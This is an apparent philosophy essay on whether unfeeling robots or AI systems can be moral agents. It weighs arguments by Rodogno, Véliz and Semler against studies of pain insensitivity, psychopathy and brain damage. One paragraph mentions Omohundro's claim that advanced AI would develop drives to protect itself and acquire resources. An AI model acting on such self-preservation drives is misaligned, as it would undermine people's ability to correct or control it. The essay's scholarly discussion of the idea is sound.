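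A critic might say that I would be too quick to treat this as showing that moral agents need feelings, since McDowell requires motivation. Semler thinks a robot could want to do what is right and act on that desire without feeling anything. To exclude such a robot, the neo-sentimentalist has to add that being moved in the right way is itself a feeling. David McNaughton comes close to saying this when he writes that seeing a situation in a certain way "may itself be a way of caring or feeling", but this leaves open whether a robot could see it that way without caring or feeling.

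Semler also denies that the blind woman has to miss these inferences. She can learn that blue makes people feel calm and study the neural mechanisms that explain why. She may even work out some connections herself, such as that red evokes anger because people associate it with fire and blood. A robot could likewise learn that breezy apologies make people angrier, and why.

The natural reply is that she is learning all this from people who can see. If nobody could see, she would have nothing to learn, and when she comes to a combination of colours that no sighted person has described, she can only extrapolate. Sentimentalists have long made a similar point about moral rules. Adam Smith thought that people make most of their moral judgements by applying general rules, but that they formed those rules by induction from their emotional responses to particular cases. Edward Westermarck traced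 the acceptance of such rules to an "emotional sanction" in the mind of the person judging. On this view, people can make moral judgements without emotion only because somebody once responded emotionally, and all of a robot's moral knowledge would be second-hand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Adam Pelser's view that someone who never feels awe can still know from other people that a thing is sublime, although she has no direct acquaintance with that quality. Pelser thinks emotions acquaint people with value, but his example seems to presuppose that she has the concept of the sublime, because she could not otherwise know that the thing is sublime. Shaun Nichols uses emotion to explain why people treat some rules as moral and others as mere conventions, and he bases this partly on evidence about psychopaths. But he also allows that a person can apply a moral rule in a particular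 case without feeling any emotion at the time.

Rodogno's argument would be stronger if beings with borrowed rules failed badly as soon as they met a case unlike those from which people drew the rules. The sceptic cannot assume this, because language models regularly apply "wrong" to new cases, though nobody knows whether they feel anything.

Semler's remaining objection is that nobody should assume in advance that a being without feelings would misuse the concept of wrongness. A philosophical zombie, for instance, would use it just as humans do. It may be an open empirical question whether engineers could build a system that used the concept correctly without being conscious, and Semler sees no reason to rule out such a system.

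Rodogno's argument concerns when guilt is *warranted*, whereas the zombie's mistake is about what it feels. It tells the daughter that it feels terrible when it feels nothing, and one might object that a being that is always mistaken about whether it feels guilty has not mastered guilt. But a nurse who felt no guilt might lie to the daughter about feeling it and still know that she ought to have felt it.

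A more promising reply is to give up the assumption that guilt is essentially a conscious feeling. Many contemporary sentimentalists already define moral attitudes by their role in a person's psychology, because moral thoughts do not seem to share any one feel. Guilt might similarly be whatever state makes people go over what they did, confess to it, make amends and avoid doing it again. A zombie would then have guilt, and its grasp of wrongness would not count against neo-sentimentalism. But this reply would greatly weaken the argument, which would no longer exclude unfeeling robots as such, only robots that had no state that worked like guilt. Kauppinen advises sentimentalists to stop relying on functional role and go back to Hume and Smith, which would keep the argument's original force but leave it open to the zombie counterexample.

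Rodogno also argues that people need emotions during their moral development in childhood if they are to grasp what moral wrongness is. Semler answers that people often form concepts without being aware of it, and that a being might acquire moral concepts from examples or explicit definitions. How a being came to have the concept also may not matter. Learning to play a sonata takes years of practice, but someone who woke up one morning able to play it would really be playing it.

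### Judging that guilt is fitting without feeling it

The argument depends most on the premise that nobody can become competent at judging when guilt is warranted without being able to feel it. Semler does not dispute that moral agents need moral concepts. Neo-sentimentalism is much more controversial than that claim, but even a complete defence of it would not establish the premise about guilt. If we think, with Gibbard, that it is rational for the nurse to feel guilty, we are making a judgement about a feeling, and people constantly make judgements about feelings they do not have.

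Gibbard's account of these judgements seems to leave room for a judge who has no feelings. In later work he treats normative thoughts as contingency plans, which settle what to do in situations that may never arise. A being that could not feel guilt might still decide that anyone who can feel it should do so after breaking a promise out of laziness. A sceptic could object that a plan to feel guilty is empty in a being that could never carry it out. This objection seems to me the most interesting line for a defender of Rodogno to pursue, but the defender would have to show that such a plan is empty when it concerns other people's guilt as well as one's own.

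Saying that wrongness itself depends on human emotions does not help either. Even if nothing would be funny had no human being ever been amused, someone who cannot be amused might still be able to tell what is funny. D'Arms and Jacobson ground values of this sort in facts about human sentiments, while also treating the facts about value as fundamental. *The alchemists* (2025) doubts that they can do both. If the values do rest on facts about human sentiments, a robot could study those facts. Christine Tappolet makes a claim about concepts that is closer to what Rodogno needs. She thinks that part of having an evaluative concept is realising that emotional responses are the standard basis for applying it. But a robot could realise this, much as a deaf historian of music can realise that people judge tunes by listening to them.

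The premise is most plausible for a concept like *funny*. A comedy editor who had never been amused could learn which jokes make audiences laugh, but few writers would trust her opinion of a new one, because people can say so little about what makes a joke funny. They can say much more about what makes an act wrong. If someone asks the daughter why she thinks the nurse did wrong, she will mention the promise, the fall and the lack of any excuse, and will not offer her own anger as evidence. A robot could know those three facts.

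Some philosophers answer that emotion allows people to see such facts as reasons. Jonathan Mitchell argues that fear normally presents its target as calling for fear, so a frightened man may see the dog's threatening posture as a reason to be afraid, when otherwise he would have seen only the posture. Anger might do the same for a broken promise. Many who think emotions are a source of moral knowledge go further and hold that nobody could come to know basic moral truths without emotional experience. Even they can accept that people infer other moral truths from the basic ones, so a robot given the basic truths by its makers could work out a great deal. And if emotion is only one way of recognising a reason, the premise is false, because it requires emotion to be the only way.

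Berker challenges D'Arms and Jacobson's claim that there is no "response-independent" account of when fear, pride and amusement are fitting, meaning roughly an account that does not refer back to those emotions. If fear fits whatever is likely to do serious harm, a fearless robot could learn when fear is fitting by learning what is likely to do serious harm. Similarly, guilt might fit when someone has knowingly let another person down, without an excuse, because she cared too little about them. If that is right, a robot could learn when guilt is warranted without ever feeling it. To defend the premise, a neo-sentimentalist would have to find cases that every such account gets wrong and that only a being capable of guilt could get right.

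## The experience of pain and the understanding of harm

A care worker in a hurry pulls an old man out of his chair by his arthritic shoulder, and he cries out. Rodogno holds that the care worker is a moral agent only if she is the kind of being that could feel guilty about this. Véliz, in her paper on moral zombies, starts with a more basic requirement, that the care worker know what it is like to be hurt. She argues that a being that has never felt pain or pleasure cannot understand what it does to people when it harms them, and so cannot be a moral agent, even if it treats them gently.

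A newborn baby can feel pain but presumably not guilt, and the same might be true of a robot. Requiring moral agents to feel pain therefore excludes fewer beings than requiring them to feel guilt. Véliz thinks sentience is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient, and she leaves open whether guilt and compassion are also necessary. If they are, sentience is still the more basic requirement, because she thinks a being that felt nothing could not have either emotion.

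### Véliz's argument

Véliz observes that most accounts of moral agency rest on autonomy, responsibility, or both. She considers eight senses of "autonomy" that the philosopher Nomy Arpaly distinguished. The two that help identify moral agents are governing oneself and responding to reasons, and Véliz thinks the first requires the second. Most of the others don't help, because things that aren't moral agents can meet them. A tornado can move about without other people's help, and a chess computer does something like thinking independently of others. Responsibility also requires responding to reasons, because responsible people answer to others for what they do and so must be able to recognise other people's interests and claims. On either account, then, a moral agent must be able to respond to moral reasons.

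Many moral reasons are facts about what hurts or benefits people. Véliz holds that nobody can treat such a fact as a reason without understanding it, and that understanding it requires some experience of pain and pleasure. On this view, a being that feels nothing cannot respond to these reasons, so it is neither autonomous nor responsible in the relevant sense.

To illustrate what she thinks is missing, Véliz describes a robot that offers to carry a neighbour's heavy shopping only because it is programmed to. She denies that the robot wants to relieve the neighbour's arms, because it has no desires and does not know what aching arms feel like. These are separate failings, since a sadist knows what aching arms feel like but has no desire to relieve them. Only the second concerns the understanding of harm.

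Véliz also says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it. This was a fair description of most software in 2021, but people now routinely change what a language model does by giving it a reason in plain English. A robot running on such a model might well stop offering to help if the neighbour explained that her physiotherapist wanted her to carry the bags. The claim about inflexibility no longer excludes that robot from moral agency, so Véliz has to rely on the claim about feeling.

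Another of her examples avoids this problem because its zombie behaves as flexibly as a person. A woman asks the zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Most people understand her complaint because they have felt similar pain themselves. Véliz describes sentience as the basis of an "internal moral lab", in which people imagine the consequences of an action, flinch at the thought of an injury or smile at the thought of a friend's pleasure, and are motivated accordingly. An AI that felt nothing would have "values" only in the sense of items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

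### Her replies to three objections

A functionalist will say that a robot is a moral agent if it responds to reasons, avoids harm and improves when people criticise it. Véliz doubts that engineers will ever build a full functional equivalent of a human moral agent, because a program can only follow proxies for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry is a fair proxy for not making them suffer, but it would forbid vaccinating children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but the program will still go wrong in the next unforeseen case. This objection, like others to rule-following machines, is weaker against systems that learn from examples. It also doesn't apply to the zombie, which makes no more mistakes than a human does.

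Her more important worry is that if people blame algorithms, the people who design and use them will escape blame. She adds that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because the robot doesn't value freedom. She may well be right about both, but the belief that robots are moral agents could have bad effects and still be true. The designers could also share the blame with the robot, as an employer sometimes does with an employee.

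A second objection appeals to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would develop "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources, because these would help them achieve almost any goal. If machines have drives, perhaps they could also have moral motivation. Véliz replies that "drive" is only a metaphor here, since the machine feels no urge like hunger. She thinks an agent can change course in response to a reason only if it can feel the pull of that reason. This premise is very close to her conclusion, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that conclusion.

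The third objection is that algorithms fall short because they are not yet intelligent enough, not because they lack feeling. Véliz answers that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A chess program that objected to its work as frivolous could at least shut itself down in protest. She also cites psychopaths, who can be highly intelligent but, in her view, still fail to appreciate morality. These cases support her claim that intelligence is not enough, but they don't show that the experience of pain is what's missing.

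### Harms that one has never felt

Semler accepts that moral agents need moral understanding but argues that they can have it without feeling anything. People can think about pain through how it feels from the inside or through the third-personal concept they use when somebody else is in pain. A being with only the third-personal concept could know that those in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the being to work out its obligations and how to fulfil them.

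In support, Semler points out that people often understand the moral significance of things they haven't experienced. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. A man can understand why it matters how colleagues treat a woman at work, and saying otherwise would excuse him too easily for ignoring it. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. Semler also quotes the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that someone outside an oppressed group may not know exactly what its members' pain feels like, but that what matters is "that (and perhaps how much)" they were hurt.

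The octopus is the best of these examples because the gap between its experience and ours is so wide. Véliz could still say that people know what it is for something to feel bad, and that when they call the octopus's state suffering, they suppose it feels bad too. Dror's remark allows a similar answer, since it is about people who have all been hurt in some way. But a robot could learn a good deal about "how much" a treatment hurts by asking residents which of two treatments they would rather avoid and finding out what they would give up to avoid it.

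I think another of Semler's examples supports Véliz instead. Mel has been sad but never depressed, and a depressed friend could fairly criticise her for suggesting that her sadness lets her understand depression. Semler concludes that understanding does not come from extrapolating from one's own feelings. But the friend is presumably complaining that Mel has never felt anything like depression, which makes sense only if feeling something like it would help her understand.

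### Hills's six abilities

Whether a being without feelings could understand harm also depends on what understanding is. Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, who analyses understanding why something is so as a set of six abilities. In the case of the old man's shoulder, the moral claim is that pulling him up was wrong, and the reason is that it hurt him badly when the care worker could have used a hoist. Someone who understands why it was wrong can:

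1. follow another person's explanation of why it was wrong;
2. explain why it was wrong in her own words;
3. conclude, from the fact that it hurt him and a hoist was free, that it was wrong or probably wrong;
4. draw the corresponding conclusion in a similar but different case;
5. give the right reason when told that it was wrong;
6. give the right reason when told that something similar was wrong.

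The list excludes someone who has only memorised that an act is wrong. A trainee who knows not to pull residents by the shoulder only because her manager told her may not know whether it is also wrong to pull them by the wrist.

Semler argues that none of the six requires consciousness, because they are all abilities to reason and to apply moral concepts in new situations. This is most convincing for the first, second, third and fifth, where someone has already supplied either the reason or the verdict in a familiar case. The fourth and sixth also look like reasoning, but they depend on seeing which new cases resemble the old one. Peeling a plaster off a ninety-year-old's arm looks harmless but can hurt a great deal because her skin is so thin. A carer who has had a plaster pulled off her own arm is likely to think of this, but one who has never felt pain might need someone to tell her. Even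 if she reasoned faultlessly about the shoulder, she could fail to notice that the plaster raised the same question.

Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, argues that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. Semler replies that Sliwa treats emotional experience as only one of several routes to moral understanding. A being without feelings might have a less rich understanding of why an act is wrong and still understand enough to be a moral agent.

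In the doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), supervised by Véliz and Hills, Semler argues that existing AI systems lack moral understanding. Semler also concludes that a lack of consciousness would bar a machine from some roles in the moral community, though not from moral agency itself.

### How much experience is enough

Véliz's 2021 paper already contains an answer to Semler's examples of the refugee and the octopus. She requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain. The people in Semler's examples all have some sense of pleasure and pain, so the examples don't show that a being could be a moral agent without it.

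Semler concedes that it remains partly speculative to claim that a being could have moral understanding without consciousness, since no existing being does. But Semler thinks that those who require even a little acquaintance with pain must still explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and why such slight acquaintance should help anyone understand morality more broadly.

A being that had never felt anything could learn that people avoid pain, complain about it and pay to be rid of it. Véliz can reasonably argue that this would not teach the being why pain is bad in itself, since the same facts are true of parking fines. Pain is bad in itself because of how it feels, and the being would have to take that on trust. Semler could reply that people often act on trust, and that a robot that took the badness of pain on trust could still treat it as a reason.

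The second is harder for Véliz. A stubbed toe may give someone a faint idea of labour pain, but it is difficult to see how it helps them understand why it is wrong to secretly read a resident's letters if he never finds out or suffers for it. Véliz could say that people value privacy because exposure usually hurts, and that nobody could understand this without having been hurt. She would then need a similar explanation for every wrong that doesn't cause pain.

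Véliz bears a somewhat heavier burden of proof, because she claims that no unfeeling being could be a moral agent, whereas Semler claims only that one could be. She plausibly explains how humans come to understand harm, but she hasn't shown that there is no other way to understand it. Semler's counterexample is a zombie that has hurt someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. This is not decisive either, because Semler stipulates that the zombie has these abilities, and anyone who shares Véliz's intuition will say that it is reciting explanations it doesn't understand.

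### People born unable to feel pain

A few people come close to providing a test of whether understanding other people's pain requires having felt bodily pain. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* describes people who, from birth, never feel pain in any part of the body. They can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but they cannot sense that a hot drink is burning their tongue. If having felt bodily pain is necessary, they should be bad at understanding other people's pain.

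*Is pain the price of empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. *Misery and Empathy*, a blog post by Neurocritic (2006), describes the method. The twelve patients showed no discomfort and did not pull away when the researchers pricked and pinched them or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius. They then rated from 1 to 10 how painful various situations would be, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller, and judged pain from facial expressions. They also rated the pain in clips of accidents, including a gymnast falling from a bar, without seeing or hearing the injured person's reaction.

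The patients rated the described situations much as the comparison group did, and saw pain in faces about as readily. Their ratings of the accident clips were lower and more variable, and they felt less distress. Patients with more emotional empathy tended to judge the pain of others to be greater, but there was no such link in the comparison group. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people without normal experience of pain can recognise and empathise with it in others, but may greatly underestimate it when emotional cues are missing.

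This pattern is what one would expect from Hills's list. The patients did well when the question described the situation in words or a face showed the pain. They did worse when they had to work out from the event itself how much it hurt, as a carer has to with the plaster. So personal experience of pain seems to help people notice harm, and a robot without it might overlook a resident who never complains. But the deficit was partial and varied considerably between patients, and it looks more like difficulty noticing harm than a failure to understand what harm is.

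In 2009, Danziger studied the brain activity behind these judgements with Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron. *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that they scanned 13 patients who could not feel pain and 13 healthy people as they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. According to one theory of empathy, people understand another's pain by simulating it with their own pain circuits, so the patients' brains should have responded differently. Danziger told Science News that the team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups" (*I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*). Instead, both groups showed similar activity in the anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers had associated with pain.

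The patients' brain activity does not show that they were feeling pain. In 2016, Medical Xpress reported a University College London study in which people with no sense of pain also showed activity in the so-called pain matrix, a set of brain areas whose activity many researchers had taken as a sign of pain. The UCL team concluded that this activity is not specific to pain. Danziger's team suggested that the activity in their own study might reflect how upsetting the scenes were. Among their patients, but not the healthy group, those with higher empathy scores showed more activity in midline regions involved in taking another person's perspective. These patients may have been working out with effort what other people grasp more automatically.

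Researchers disagree about what to emphasise in these results. *The Anatomy of Suffering* describes people with the condition as having blunted responses to the pain of others, while *Pain suffering and the self* (2024) stresses that they do feel distress at images of injury. These can both be true, since the patients' distress at the accident clips was weaker but not absent. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* raises the possibility that a brain which develops without pain finds other ways of responding to pain in others. If so, the patients' success would show how a human brain can compensate, and a robot might have no comparable ability.

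Studies that temporarily dull pain avoid this complication, but their results are mixed. The hypnosis study found weaker brain responses to other people's pain. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, a placebo gel reduced pain in the right hands of 45 people, but they showed as much empathy for injuries to right hands as to left ones. In any case, the participants had felt pain before, so they already had the acquaintance with it that Véliz requires.

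The patients have something close to it too. *The Stuff of Superheroes* describes Paul, a 34-year-old with the condition, who as a child broke his own fingers when his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner. He says he finds it hard to empathise with people in pain. But he has lost several family members, and he knows grief and unrequited love as well as anyone. Danziger suggested that people like Paul may understand physical pain by relating it to emotional pain they have felt.

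If Véliz means that a moral agent must have felt *bodily* pain, Paul is a counterexample. If he broke someone else's fingers on purpose, hardly anyone would excuse him because his own had never hurt. On the more charitable reading, she means that a moral agent must have felt bad in some way. Paul meets that condition, so his case is not evidence against it. Testing it would require someone who had never felt pain, grief, fear or disappointment but could still explain why hurting people is wrong. None of the patients in these studies was like that. A robot might be, but its correct answers would not show whether Véliz is right, because she and Semler disagree about whether giving such answers amounts to understanding.

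## Psychopathy, brain damage and autism as tests of the emotional condition

Some people feel much less guilt and compassion than others, and philosophers on both sides of the debate about robots cite them as evidence. If people who have never felt guilt cannot tell right from wrong, that supports Rodogno's claim that nobody can know when guilt is warranted without being able to feel it. If they judge about as well as everyone else, the claim looks doubtful even for humans and is a weaker argument against moral agency in robots.

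The usual example is psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of guilt and empathy. Assessors in prisons and secure hospitals usually measure it with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. The common threshold is 25 or 30 points out of 40. Neurologists have also studied patients with damage to a part of the brain needed for guilt and compassion. Autism entered the debate because some philosophers oversimplified it as a lack of empathy.

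### Telling moral rules from conventions

A three-year-old will agree that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but not that hitting is. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes the moral/conventional task, in which an experimenter lists misdeeds and asks whether each would still be wrong if someone in authority permitted it. If Semler is right that a moral agent plausibly has to tell the two kinds of rule apart, failing this task would count seriously against someone's being a moral agent.

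In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the task to twenty psychiatric patients, ten with high psychopathy scores and ten with low ones. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the law classed these patients as having "Psychopathic Disorder". The psychopaths did not reliably distinguish moral from conventional misdeeds. Blair's explanation was that they feel no empathy with victims, so they do not see suffering as a special reason against an act and regard hurting someone as simply against the rules, like parking on a double yellow line.

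Psychopaths' mistakes do not quite fit this explanation. If they thought all rules were conventions, they should have said that hitting was fine with permission. Instead they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. Blair suspected they were trying to look reformed in the hope of an earlier release. Other writers take the answers at face value and suggest that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

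Later results were also mixed. Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam (2010) tested 115 young male offenders and found that, under ordinary rules, those with high psychopathy scores drew the distinction just as well as the others did. When the experimenters changed the rules so that an authority permitted the act, the high scorers separated the two kinds of misdeed less clearly than those with mid-range scores did.

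Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, removed the incentive to look strict. They told 109 imprisoned offenders that half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to identify those acts. Total psychopathy score did not predict how well the offenders did. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in their responses, and those who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

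Levy objects that this was a different task. Blair had asked the patients what they themselves thought, but an offender could pass the new test by predicting what most people think, just as an anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning them herself. This is a good objection to inferring that psychopaths hold ordinary moral beliefs. It helps Rodogno less, because his argument depends on what people without moral emotions can *do*. An offender who sorts the acts correctly has some of the competence that Rodogno ties to feeling guilt, even if he learned it from other people and shares none of their moral judgments.

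The task is also a rough measure of moral understanding. A boxer can give his opponent permission to punch him, although hitting people is a moral matter. Pinching someone hurts, but it is probably less wrong than blocking a motorway entrance at rush hour. Levy concludes that the task cannot test morality as such, and a person might fail parts of it while understanding a good deal about right and wrong.

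### Dilemmas and moral reasoning

Most research on psychopaths' moral judgement uses other methods. In sacrificial dilemmas, people decide whether to harm one person to save several, for instance by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge to stop a runaway train. In tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's work, they read about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rank the reasons for and against. Fear of punishment counts as a low stage of moral development, and appeals to universal principles as a high one.

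Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of these two kinds, with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and atypical moral judgement was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, which was not statistically significant. It was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the overall figure may be too high.

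Even this small effect is hard to interpret. For the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues counted willingness to sacrifice one person as atypical, but a convinced utilitarian would give the same answer on principle. The standard dilemmas cannot distinguish someone who would push the man because they care a great deal about the five people on the track from someone who simply does not mind killing.

Newer studies, such as *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a preregistered study of 443 people, try to do so with the CNI model. They vary whether an act has good or bad consequences overall and whether a moral norm forbids or requires it. They use the pattern of answers to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for doing nothing. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the model, reports that people with more psychopathic traits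 are consistently less sensitive to moral norms. Marshall's correlation may therefore hide a larger difference.

The same review describes an experiment on whether such people know the norms. Some participants said whether they themselves found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own standards and in their grasp of society's. This gives Rodogno some support, though the participants were online workers, not diagnosed psychopaths. Many samples in the meta-analysis also consisted of students or members of the public.

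Judging an act is also different from being willing to do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both "Is it acceptable to …?" and "Would you …?" about the same dilemmas. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially the emotional ones, were more willing to sacrifice someone but no more likely to call it acceptable. Among criminal offenders, *Rational, emotional, or both?* found no meaningful link between total psychopathy score and moral decisions, because different parts of the score were linked to different decisions. An offender's high total may come partly from impulsiveness, which is a poor measure of how much he feels.

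### How much empathy psychopaths lack

All these studies are relevant to robots only if psychopaths feel less than other people. Campos, Pasion and colleagues analysed 477 records covering 142,692 people and found that groups higher in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of the people in the high-psychopathy groups have more affective empathy than the average person in the comparison groups, so these groups can hardly be described as unfeeling.

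Larsen, McLaren and colleagues doubt that there is a deficit, at least in people assessed with the Hare checklist. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises their 2025 review of 66 studies, with 5,711 participants. The studies reported 1,672 tests of empathy or of the ability to recognise emotions, and only about 11 per cent gave a statistically significant result. Counting significant results is a crude method, because a small study can easily miss a modest difference. But if small samples had caused the studies to miss a real deficit, those with more statistical power should have found differences more often, and they found them less often.

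Clinicians diagnose psychopathy partly by judging that someone lacks empathy and remorse, and according to the review, these judgements may often be wrong. Questionnaires can also mislead, because a manipulative person can describe himself as kind. If Larsen and colleagues are right, many psychopaths may have empathy, so their normal moral judgement is not evidence that people can judge morally without it. Sceptics about robots would also have to stop citing psychopaths as people who are immoral because they lack empathy.

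### Brain damage in adulthood and in infancy

The loss of feeling is much clearer in some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six people who had this damage from a burst aneurysm or tumour surgery in adulthood. A neuropsychologist rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and their families' reports. Five of the six received the worst possible rating on all three. Their intelligence was generally intact, and earlier research had found that similar patients still know social and moral norms.

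The six patients judged 50 scenarios, as did 12 healthy people and 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The three groups gave similar answers on non-moral scenarios and on moral ones without direct personal violence. All six patients agreed with everyone else about easy personal cases, such as abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of looking after it. The patients differed only in hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a group of people. Their odds of approving the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy participants and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group.

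Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, one against hurting people and another in favor of saving as many as possible. These rules conflict in the hard cases but not in the easy ones, and in the hard cases most people also feel a strong aversion to the killing, which the patients lack. If this is right, the patients give Rodogno's critics a strong example of how someone with very little guilt or empathy can get most moral questions right and differ from other people mainly on questions that already divide them.

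However, the patients have not simply lost emotion. In another experiment, Koenigs and Daniel Tranel had patients with this kind of damage play a game in which one player offers to share money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The patients were unusually likely to reject unfair offers, even though this left them with nothing. *The role of social cognition in decision making* argues that a general change in emotional responsiveness cannot easily explain both results. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when frustrated.

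Later research has found a defect that the dilemmas did not reveal. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of studies of such patients, reports that they judge acts mostly by their outcomes and neglect intentions. Suppose a nurse tries to poison a resident, but the powder turns out to be sugar. Most people condemn her for the attempt, but these patients tend to give much more weight to the fact that nobody was hurt. If Strawson is right that resentment is a response to ill will, they are missing something close to the centre of moral practice. It is unclear whether they miss it because they lack feeling, since the review suggests that they have trouble considering anything beyond their immediate situation.

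Damage to the prefrontal cortex seems to do far more harm in infancy than in adulthood. In 1999 a team at the University of Iowa described two young adults with such early injuries. A vehicle had run over one when she was 15 months old, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other when he was three months old. Both had normal intelligence, stable middle-class homes and well-adjusted siblings. Both lied, stole, attacked people, neglected their own children and showed no remorse. Patients injured as adults usually do not behave like this; the Iowa team had studied more than 25 of them and found that they generally harmed themselves more than anyone else.

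The two young adults also reasoned poorly about morality. When given Kohlberg's dilemmas, they thought mainly about how to avoid punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. Patients injured as adults can usually answer such questions sensibly in a laboratory, even if they manage their own lives badly. Presumably the patients injured as adults learnt morality while their emotions were intact and kept that knowledge, whereas the two injured in infancy never acquired it.

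This supports Rodogno's claim that people need emotions in childhood to grasp moral wrongness. It also weakens the apparent counterevidence from the adult patients, who judged well without much guilt. They had felt guilt for decades, and their sound judgements may have depended on that experience, which a robot that had never felt anything would lack.

But two patients are very few, and they may have lacked more than moral emotion. They kept choosing cards that paid well at once but lost money in the long run, and neither learned from repeated attempts at a puzzle. Children learn many moral rules through praise and punishment, so a child who cannot learn from reward and punishment will have trouble with morality whether or not she can feel guilty. The Iowa researchers suggested that other teaching methods might work. They later described seven people with early prefrontal damage; five fitted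 the same general pattern, and one had no significant social or intellectual impairment.

The resemblance to psychopathy is also only partial. The two patients' aggression was impulsive and their lies were almost childishly obvious, while psychopaths are known for planned violence. Tranel says in the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency*, a report on a later study of early injuries, that psychopaths' brains look entirely normal on an ordinary scan.

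### Empathy and autism

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism in 2002 to argue that empathy is not necessary for moral agency. She thought that autistic people lack empathy, yet many of them deliberate carefully about right and wrong and try hard to do what is right. She took this to favour Kant over Hume, because a concern to act on reasons, rather than fellow feeling, seemed to move them. If she is right, a robot's lack of empathy would not by itself exclude it from moral agency.

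Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had conflated two kinds of empathy. As Semler reports the argument, psychopaths have high cognitive and low affective empathy, while the reverse is true of autistic people, who may misread a face but feel another person's suffering when they know about it. Since autistic people are moral agents and psychopaths, on Aaltola's view, are not, she concludes that affective empathy is the kind that matters for moral agency.

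Research since Kennett's paper has mostly undermined her premise. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues measured brain responses in people watching someone close to them receive a painful stimulus. Weaker responses were associated with alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions, rather than with autism itself. Alexithymia is more common among autistic people, but many do not have it, and some non-autistic people do. The sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that the difficulty in reading others is mutual, because non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people. It would be a mistake to treat autistic people in general as examples of morality without empathy.

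Kennett's counterexample therefore fails against anyone who thinks affective empathy is required for moral agency. That does not establish Aaltola's own view, because her argument also depends on the claims that psychopaths are not moral agents and that their low affective empathy is the reason. Semler doubts both claims. A being with only cognitive empathy could still accurately represent how its choices would affect everyone, and Semler thinks this gives it all the resources a moral agent needs.

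### What is wrong with the psychopath

Levy would excuse most psychopaths from most blame, and this reading helps the sceptic about robots most. Levy thinks the blame someone deserves depends on what they thought they were doing. A psychopath may know that an act will cause distress and that others forbid it. But if distress has no special importance for him, he cannot be defying a moral reason, because he has never recognised it as one. He resembles an anthropologist who breaks a local taboo she does not believe in.

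Levy's other argument is about planning and has little to do with guilt or compassion. Some psychopaths seem unable to imagine themselves vividly in the past or future. One told interviewers that he planned to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, though he had no qualifications for any of them. Levy infers that such people only dimly grasp that their victims have lives to plan, and so cannot intend the distinctive harm of wrecking someone's plans. A robot might feel nothing and still keep track of what a resident hoped to do next year, so this argument would not clearly excuse it. Levy also accepts that the excuse may not cover more capable psychopaths, who can carry out long-term plans.

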